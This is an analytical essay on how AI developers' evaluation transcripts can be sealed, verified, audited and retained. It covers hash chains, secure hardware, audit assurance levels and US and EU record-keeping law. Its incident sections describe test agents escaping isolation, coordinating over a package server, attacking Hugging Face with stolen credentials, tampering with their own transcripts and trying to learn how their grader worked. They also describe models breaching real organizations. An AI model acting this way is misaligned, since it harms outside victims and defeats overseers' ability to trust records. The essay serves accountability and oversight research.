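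The developer could still rebuild the entire chain after changing a run. To prevent this, it sends the latest hash to a timestamping service, which signs it with the date and time without seeing the transcripts. After that, a rebuilt chain will not match the signed hash. *Mandato* notes that in the European Union, timestamps and seals from specially approved providers carry a presumption of integrity under the eIDAS regulation, so anyone claiming that the data had changed would have to prove it.

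The developer can also enter its hashes in an append-only log, where people can add entries but can't remove any unnoticed. *Right to History* (2026) follows the model of Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Such a log combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole collection. To prove that one transcript belongs to a set of 200, the developer need only supply about 8 other hashes. A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged. Even for a log of 80 million events, these proofs take up only about 3 kilobytes.

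Sealing complicates deletion, since removing an old record breaks the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) offers the company a choice between keeping the hashes and proofs for deleted records and accepting a cutoff date before which nobody can check completeness. Keeping the hashes seems clearly better for safety tests, because a developer that lawfully deleted its transcripts after a year could still show that they had existed and when, though not what they contained.

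### Running the test inside secure hardware

Hashes and timestamps protect a file only once it exists. To protect the test itself, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running it in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and blocks access even by the machine's owner. The hardware first signs a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, which the developer and the auditor check. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted test code and data. The hardware computes hashes of all three, runs the test and signs the hashes together with the result, which goes into a public log. Neither side sees the other's secrets, which answers much of the concern that Bucknall and colleagues raise.

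The prototype ran three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and had to use a compressed version of it. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The secure run therefore cost about 48 times as much as a run on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for this work. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ratio between the ordinary processor's cost and the graphics chip's. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times, but one large model could not yet run across several of these chips.

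Everyone involved must also trust the company that makes the hardware, and the paper cites several known attacks on such environments. Running the test on several vendors' hardware would make the result harder to fake, but a breach of any one vendor's hardware could expose the model and the test questions.

### Checking that the model wrote the recorded text

A developer that doesn't use secure hardware could seal an invented transcript. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that in NovaFabric, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Karvonen and colleagues partly address this problem with a method for testing whether a given model, with given settings, produced a given text.

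The method relies on the random seed, a number from which the computer generates all the "chance" in the model's choices. For each candidate token *i*, the serving software computes

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's raw score for the token, *T* is the temperature and $g_i$ is noise generated from the seed. The token with the highest $z_i$ wins. A verifier with the same weights and seed feeds the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates how far each recorded token falls short of the winner. An honest record gives zero at nearly every position, with small gaps where rounding has tipped a close contest. The verifier averages over many tokens and compares the result with the variation between honest setups.

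Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, using about a million tokens for each setup. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A cheating provider can defeat a simpler check by adjusting the temperature until the average statistics look right, but the method still detected the cheating.

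The method had more trouble when honest providers used different types of chip. For the largest of the three models, the standard version could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in that setting, though it could when the provider and verifier used matching hardware.

The method faces bigger obstacles in safety disputes. Outsiders need the developer's help to apply it to a closed model, because it requires the weights. At the sample sizes that Karvonen and colleagues recommend, it verifies a batch of outputs as a whole, so it may not settle whether one short, disputed transcript is genuine. It also requires the recorded text, so it can check records but not replace them. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would give a stronger guarantee, but they remain impractical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one system would need about 23 days of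 preparation and 18 days of proving for a single 2,000-token answer.

### What a seal does not prove

None of these techniques shows that the test was any good. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) uses secure hardware to record which model and rubric an AI grader used and which text it read, but he says this does not prove the evaluation fair or correct. Schnabl and colleagues' design has another weakness, which is that it publishes a single overall score. Applied to tau-Bench Airline, it would have certified the flawed scores without releasing the transcripts needed to find the faults.

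A seal also does not show that the developer submitted every run. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another sealing system, expressly excludes completeness from its goals. A hash chain reveals a run missing from the middle, but if someone drops the last run, the shorter chain is still valid.

Zhu and Chang deal with this by signing and timestamping a list of planned runs before the first one begins. In their experiment, they listed 30 runs and withheld the final result. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the checking program compared it with the list and returned "inconclusive." The extra work added about 0.02% to the models' running time and 10 kilobytes of storage per run, which is too little to be a good reason for skipping it. However, their trial was small, and one operator held all the keys.

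A list made in advance still can't reveal tests that the developer ran before making it. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of runs. A set of 200 runs will contain no harmful actions about 13% of the time, so a developer that quietly runs the whole set five times has about an even chance of getting at least one clean set. If the developer could reproduce that set from its random seeds, it could then publish a list, repeat the set and seal 200 genuine transcripts with no harmful actions, even though the five sets together would contain around 10. Zhu and Chang call for independent witnesses to reduce this risk. For internal tests, a witness would have to know whenever the company ran the model, which is far more intrusive than receiving a hash.

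## The Hugging Face incident: outside investigators and OpenAI's records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server for software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

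The attack happened during an evaluation, so the evaluation record was also the main evidence of what had gone wrong. OpenAI held most of that record and let three outsiders read a large part of it. Their experience shows how much an outsider can learn when the developer grants access voluntarily and sets the terms.

### The terms of the investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also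 spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. Their private report to the company had contained over 100 excerpts. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. Their public report says at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places it marks. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgment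 of what was important, but without that statement they would not know how much the redactions mattered.

METR had published its own standard for such investigations the day before the first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it called for, which can be set against what it received:

| Access METR had called for | What it received at OpenAI |
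|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data | None, because the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |

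OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not re-run the model to test whether it would do the same in a similar situation, or find out how training had produced the behavior. They could describe only what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave in writing.

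### How the investigators got a fuller record

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts, along with a full copy of the board that arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was. On August 3 they proposed a broader dataset, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying the complete data would take much more time to assemble.

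During its second visit, METR estimated how much was missing from the transcripts. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents for only three of those. OpenAI later found three more, so the first estimate was rough. But when the company repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack, it estimated that the transcripts covered only roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back to read a more complete set.

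This check worked because the investigators had two records of the same events. An auditor of the invented server test could likewise compare the developer's transcripts with the server's login records. If the server recorded 200 sessions and the developer handed over 184 transcripts, the auditor would know to ask for the other 16.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 for any mention of the message board's location and supplied all 1,196 matching transcripts. The earlier transcripts had come from a search for signs of the intrusion, which could miss agents that had contributed in other ways. When the investigators repeated their check on the combined set, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in it. METR concludes that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one miss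 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%.

With the additional transcripts, the investigators could reconstruct how hundreds of agents had divided up their work. They also discovered that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts, and that an earlier search had missed this tampering. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. If the investigation had ended there, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the agents' activity in the attack.

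### What remained missing

Even the final dataset had gaps. Some activity disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts appear to stop early. The agents also communicated through other channels, although METR believes these carried a small minority of the messages. OpenAI copied the main board on July 20, a day after agents gained high-level access to the systems that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but cannot rule it out.

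The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated the times from clues in the transcripts, such as an agent checking the clock, and compared their estimates with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Missing timestamps are a serious defect when investigating who did what first, and a developer could avoid it by storing the time of each action with the transcript.

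Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. OpenAI helped by raising their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. It also overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying to them, though they are not confident that they would have noticed. A second model from another company would have been a useful check.

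### Altered transcripts

Agents altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, in what appeared to be small-scale tests. METR found these cases obvious once it looked for them and saw no agent succeed in erasing earlier entries. It acknowledges that it might have missed more skillful tampering, but argues that it would then have expected to see some cases of intermediate severity. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on searches by an AI reader that is known to have missed some alterations.

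In its own report, OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those systems read a different log from the transcripts METR received. Neither report explains the difference, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

The system under test altered the record, and METR noticed no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts. People usually suspect whoever kept an altered record, but on those facts alone an adverse inference against OpenAI would make little sense. A court could still ask why OpenAI had left the record where the model could alter it.

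Investigators need a second record that the agent can't change, such as a log of network traffic kept on a separate system, because if the harness sealed its own log, it would seal the false entry along with everything else. An outside organization's records can serve the same purpose. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation. METR also found that the transcripts agreed with Hugging Face's account of when it cut off the agents' access.

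If a retention duty covered only transcripts, investigators could therefore have no way to check them. It would make sense for developers testing agents that can run commands to keep the relevant system logs for at least as long as the transcripts.

### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its report on August 26, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report covers the months before the attack and the company's response, most of which METR's terms excluded. Agents first left one another messages on the package server on May 12, during training. On May 26, an internal team noticed message-board activity and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server in this way, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. Heavy use by the agents brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it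 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet again. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

These may be the most important facts in either report for judging OpenAI's conduct, and they come only from OpenAI. An outside investigator would want to know what the responders saw on June 27 and why they let the run continue. METR could not pursue this because its terms excluded the company's safeguards and investigation process.

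OpenAI also drew on records that METR did not have. It searched millions of past training and evaluation runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the internal model. It reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 of 898 that no model had ever solved. This supports both organizations' view that impossible tasks pushed agents toward cheating.

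Readers cannot check several of OpenAI's more reassuring claims. The company writes that its production setup can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness and system prompt in one passage, and to those of Codex, its coding product, in another. The report does not give the number of runs for either. If agents attacked infrastructure in half of the original runs, showing a hundredfold drop with 95% confidence would take about 600 runs without an attack. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company expanded that monitoring in response to the incident, so detecting this attack would be weak evidence that it could detect an unfamiliar one.

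The report leaves out material that would have helped outside experts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the messages OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. Hugging Face's account is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI has more reason than Hugging Face to withhold some technical details, since they might reveal how it trains models, but that reason hardly applies to messages it had already shown in public.

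The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR says the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the message board, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. METR's account seems better supported, since agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. The difference matters because an agent that works out how to deceive its grader undermines every test that relies on such a grader. Settling the question would require the transcripts, which neither organization has published in full.

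OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, so where the reports agree, they do not independently confirm each other. METR did not verify OpenAI's claims, and its terms excluded doing so. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

### Should access be compulsory?

Critics of the arrangement want the law to require something closer to an air-crash investigation when an AI incident passes a set level of severity. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records from an airline and publishes its own conclusions. AI companies would have to submit to a similar investigation, in which the investigators would choose their own questions and decide what their report says. The critics argue that OpenAI currently gets credit for an independent review while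 keeping the power to narrow the review's scope, redact its findings and refuse access next time.

METR itself provides some of the best evidence for this view. In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but an investigator with legal powers would not have to consider whether a report's wording might affect their chance of being let in again.

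METR says the exercise set an "excellent precedent." OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data on request. The results appeared 37 days after OpenAI discovered its agents' role. METR also found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and employees might be more guarded if anything they said could be used in an enforcement action.

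The precedent is strongest against developers' claim that they cannot safely show outsiders raw records, since OpenAI did so for an unreleased model and protected its secrets through redaction. It is much weaker evidence that voluntary access will be enough. OpenAI turned down the broader dataset on August 3 and assembled most of it only after the investigators had shown how much was missing. Nothing obliged it to do even that, and a company with more to hide could have kept to the original two days.

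The two approaches could also be combined, with outsiders starting at the company's invitation and a public body taking over in the most serious cases. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation of causes to take weeks or months, while a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. Incident-reporting laws would not be enough on their own, because they do not necessarily give anyone access to the transcripts.

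### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on July 23 and covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Within a day, the company had found six runs in which a model had broken into the systems of real organizations. Three organizations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated to April. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

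Anthropic contacted two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30. Without the transcripts, these organizations might never have learned of the breaches, and a re-run could not have identified them as victims.

Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, but it does not say how far back the July search went. On September 9 it reported that the search, which relied on AI agents to scan the transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access. It found the runs in August while assembling material for METR, which it had engaged to review the incidents. They included a fourth breach, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that it found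 no further cases of comparable or greater severity, which leaves open the possibility of less severe ones.

These dates give some idea of how long a developer would need to keep its transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted them after 180 days, the record of the January breach would have been gone before anyone looked for it in August. With a 90-day limit, all transcripts from before April 24 would have been gone by the time the first search began.

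Keeping a sample would not have been enough. The six runs found in July made up about 1 in 23,500 of those searched. If Anthropic had kept a random 1% of its transcripts, the chance of retaining even one of the six would have been

$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 5.9\%$$

Anthropic had believed that the environments in these tests were sealed off. A rule that saved storage by keeping every transcript from tests meant to give the model access to outside systems, and only a sample of the rest, would therefore have discarded the runs that mattered.

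The transcripts of the April breaches were retained, but nobody examined them for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that closer review or live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Robinson (2026), writing for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, warns that the fullest account of an agent's actions may be in logs that an organization neither routinely keeps nor monitors. He advises organizations to decide who is responsible for these logs, and how long to keep them, before a regulator or an opponent in court asks for them.

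Anthropic has offered METR broader terms than OpenAI did. According to a news report on 93.5 The Lloyd, METR will be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak with employees who have permission to share confidential information. This access is also voluntary, but preparing the records for an outside reader has already led Anthropic to find the January breach.

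## The proposal for confidential audits of AI developers

METR read OpenAI's transcripts at OpenAI's invitation after an attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders do similar work routinely, even when nothing has gone wrong. Qualified auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against its confidential material and publish their conclusions while keeping the material secret. Investors similarly rely on auditors when they trust a company's accounts without seeing its invoices.

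Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have good reasons to keep many safety details secret, and that most readers would need an expert to interpret them anyway. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. The paper has 48 authors, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would probably get some of the auditing work. It says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

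### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit could mean three weeks of testing or several years inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. Cost estimates for these audits are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model's answers and written reasoning, a few internal documents, signed statements by the company | Most of what the company says about its own tests and practices |
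| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, full safety documentation, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not trying to deceive |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, including the model's weights, detailed logs and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
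| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks |

Auditors first get access to testing logs at AAL-2. In the invented server test, an AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests on the model and might receive a signed statement that the published 3% was accurate, but would not read the logs of the 200 runs behind it. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and read a sample of the logs. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose a developer that reports only its favorable results.

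Whether it does depends on how the auditor gets the sample. If the auditor picks 20 transcripts at random from a list of all 200 runs, the chance of getting at least one of the 16 that the developer excluded is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{184}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}} \approx 83\%$$

If the developer offers only the 184 runs it counted, the chance is zero. Brundage and colleagues recommend randomly sampling logs to protect against selective disclosure, but only for the highest levels of assurance. Drawing a random sample from a complete list takes little work, so an AAL-2 auditor should probably do it too.

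Even an AAL-3 audit could miss a developer that quietly repeated a 200-run test five times and kept the best set. Auditors would check how the company had used its processors to rule out secret training runs above an agreed size, but the repeated tests would use far less computing power than that. Only AAL-4 aims to find hidden jobs this small.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for companies whose models are within a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company could therefore meet the recommended minimum without showing an auditor any of its testing logs.

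### Evidence, documentation and refusals

From AAL-2 upward, auditors may use the company's documents to save time but should base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies might give auditors access to material including test questions, prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of model outputs, which together make up most of an evaluation record.

Auditors would keep their own record of their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning, detailed enough for another auditor to verify the results. They could also register their questions and pass marks before seeing any results. The paper proposes an oversight body modeled on the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States, and suggests that this body might have a second firm repeat an audit with the same access. That would work only if the developer still had the logs, so the proposal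 also needs a rule requiring developers to keep them.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. They cite the financial auditing standards ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. But under those standards, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence ordinarily qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, which is milder than concluding that the missing evidence was unfavorable.

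If the developer of the server test refused to hand over the 16 crashed transcripts, an auditor following the financial standards would report that it could not verify the 3% rate. An auditor following the wording of the proposal might report that the true rate was probably higher. The milder statement is easier to defend, because the auditor cannot tell from a refusal what the transcripts contain, and it would still deny the developer the endorsement it wanted. The proposal would also require the audit report to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any denial of access.

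### Access to the model and access to information about it

A developer can be generous with access to its model and still keep its test records to itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that an outside evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, which are different from the AALs:

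| Access level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, with safety filters on or off | Assertions about what the tests found | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see the probabilities behind its words | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
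| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The assertions at AL1 may be only yes-or-no answers. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but the developer decides what counts as a contradiction. If the server test had given 20% on an earlier version of the model and 3% on the released one, the developer might not consider that a contradiction.

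Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about revealing secrets could offer deeper access to the model instead of detailed information. But they also conclude that the different kinds of access do not appear to substitute for one another. The second view seems right for checking a published result, since even full access to the weights would not reveal which 16 runs the developer left out.

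The scheme places transcripts at AL3, its most experimental level, alongside access to the model's internal workings. But a company can share transcripts without giving anyone access to the weights, and Charnock and colleagues say that it may choose a different level for each kind of access. A regulator concerned with the accuracy of system cards could therefore ask for AL3 information with only AL1 access to the model.

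Evaluators can make little use of more information unless they have time to read it. The 20 business days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

### What developers offer, and what they keep back

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out its members' shared position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on their practices. The report supports outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm a developer's findings, test a model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors.

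To confirm a developer's findings, assessors can repeat selected tests, review the methods, or examine the reasoning that leads from results to a safety claim. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, important for safety, or close to a danger threshold. But it warns that exact repetition may not be feasible when the methods would reveal sensitive information or depend on company secrets, or when the developer cannot safely share its infrastructure.

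These are sound reasons not to expect a perfect re-run, but they strengthen the case for showing an assessor the original transcripts. If nobody outside the company can recreate a test, the record is the only way to check what happened in it. A review of the methods cannot replace the record because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, it cannot catch errors that emerge only when the test runs.

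Developers have stronger reasons to withhold transcripts from the public than from a vetted auditor. Charnock and colleagues accept that transcripts of internal tests could reveal information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in a model's safeguards, or the software that makes an agent more capable. An evaluator that works for several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. The paper recommends removing sensitive details that do not affect the results and giving the most hazardous reports only to evaluators with strong security. Brundage and colleagues add arrangements used in company mergers, where a small team reads secret files in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

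The proposal would also allow an AI system to summarize material that is too sensitive to share. This is riskier, because an auditor who saw only the summary could not notice a slant like the one METR found in its AI reader at OpenAI.

Until recently, developers offered much less than either scheme describes. Brundage and colleagues found that even the deepest pilots of 2025 gave reviewers only testing through an ordinary interface, some internal documents, the models' written reasoning, versions of the models with fewer safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. OpenAI had shown outside reviewers drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released, and had published excerpts from its testing agreements. It went well beyond this in 2026 when it released transcripts to METR, though it did so to explain an attack, not to verify a system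 card.

### Tests that the developer agrees not to log

Evaluators also need confidentiality, because a test loses its value once a developer trains a model on its questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on what evaluators send and receive, unless the evaluator consents. They report that companies often decline to guarantee even that they won't train on this material.

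A developer that keeps this promise has a legitimate reason for having no record, and nobody should infer from the missing record that the model did badly. But the promise makes the result harder to verify later. If someone disputes it after a year, only the evaluator can produce the transcripts, and the developer has no copy to compare them with.

The problem is worse when the developer does not name the evaluator. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without saying who did them, and it is usually unclear whether the evaluators are allowed to discuss their work. If Google agreed not to log such a test, a reader who doubted the result would not know whom to ask for the transcripts.

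A strict ban on logging also conflicts with security. Evaluators may receive a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and Charnock and colleagues consider the risk that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack. The protections they list include a record of who connected and what they did.

To satisfy both sides, the developer could log only the model version, the settings, the time of each request and a hash of the text, while the evaluator keeps the text itself for an agreed period. In a dispute, the hashes would show whether the evaluator's transcripts matched what had passed through the developer's servers. A system card that relies on such a test should state who holds the transcripts and for how long.

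### Paying auditors and finding enough of them

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can drop the ones they dislike. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron's accounting fraud came to light. They say payment must not depend on an audit's findings, but recognize that an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. AAL-3 would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry levy as possible sources. They don't choose one, but call for progress toward such alternatives by the end of 2026.

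Other professions often question an auditor's independence when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To keep every client below 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients of similar size, and there may not be enough leading AI developers for several firms to do this. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may have to be higher in this field, although auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

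The shortage of experts creates a similar problem. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models, and that METR has between 21 and 50 staff. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would examine. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. A team member who decides which transcripts to show the lead auditor could therefore profit from a clean report. Barring shareholders from that job would make the shortage worse, but seems necessary if the audit is to persuade skeptics.

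### Who sees the audit report

Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions, with its objections kept on file. The full report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary, which the company could write itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over what to remove, a recourse METR did not have at OpenAI.

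Confidential audits would be a clear improvement for the public, but they offer less to someone the model has harmed. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer could use a favorable audit in court as evidence that it had behaved responsibly. The customer whose server failed would then face a conclusion based on transcripts that only the developer and its auditor had read. To challenge it, the customer would need a right to see those transcripts, which a confidential audit does not provide.

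## Record-keeping duties in American state law and the EU AI Act

The new American laws on advanced AI would not give the customer a right to see the transcripts either. California, New York and Illinois now require developers to publish information about safety, but only a state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. Under the EU AI Act, the power to demand a developer's records belongs to the European Commission. The effect of these laws therefore depends on which records officials and auditors can see, and on whether the developer still has them.

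The three state laws apply to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," which have annual revenue above $500 million. The laws focus on catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident by carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control. They could cover the invented server test, since an agent that disables monitoring may be starting to evade control, but they would not cover a customer-service test like tau-Bench.

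### California: a system card is enough

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may do this in a system card, where the sentence "The model attempted to disable monitoring in about 3% of runs" could satisfy the law for that test. SB 53 does not require the developer to publish the number of runs or its reason for excluding 16 of them, or to save any transcripts.

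The law's only retention duty applies to redactions. A developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer of the server test would have to keep a paragraph about the 16 excluded runs only if it had written one and blacked it out, and even then it would not clearly have to keep the transcripts of those runs.

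California's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries, normally every three months, covering catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally. The public cannot obtain these under the state's public records law. SB 53 does not expressly allow either the office or the attorney general to demand the files behind a summary. The attorney general may have other investigative powers, and could obtain evidence through the court after suing, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was wrong.

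SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This ban is the part of the law most likely to bring raw records into a dispute. If the agent attacked the monitor in all 16 excluded runs and the true rate was 13%, the attorney general could argue that reporting "about 3%" was misleading, and the best evidence would be in the transcripts.

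The ban has an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. SB 53 does not specify who must prove that the exception applies. If a court treated good faith as a defense, the developer might need the transcripts to show that it had excluded the runs for a sensible reason. This gives an honest developer some incentive to keep them, but a developer that expects its transcripts to look bad has an incentive not to.

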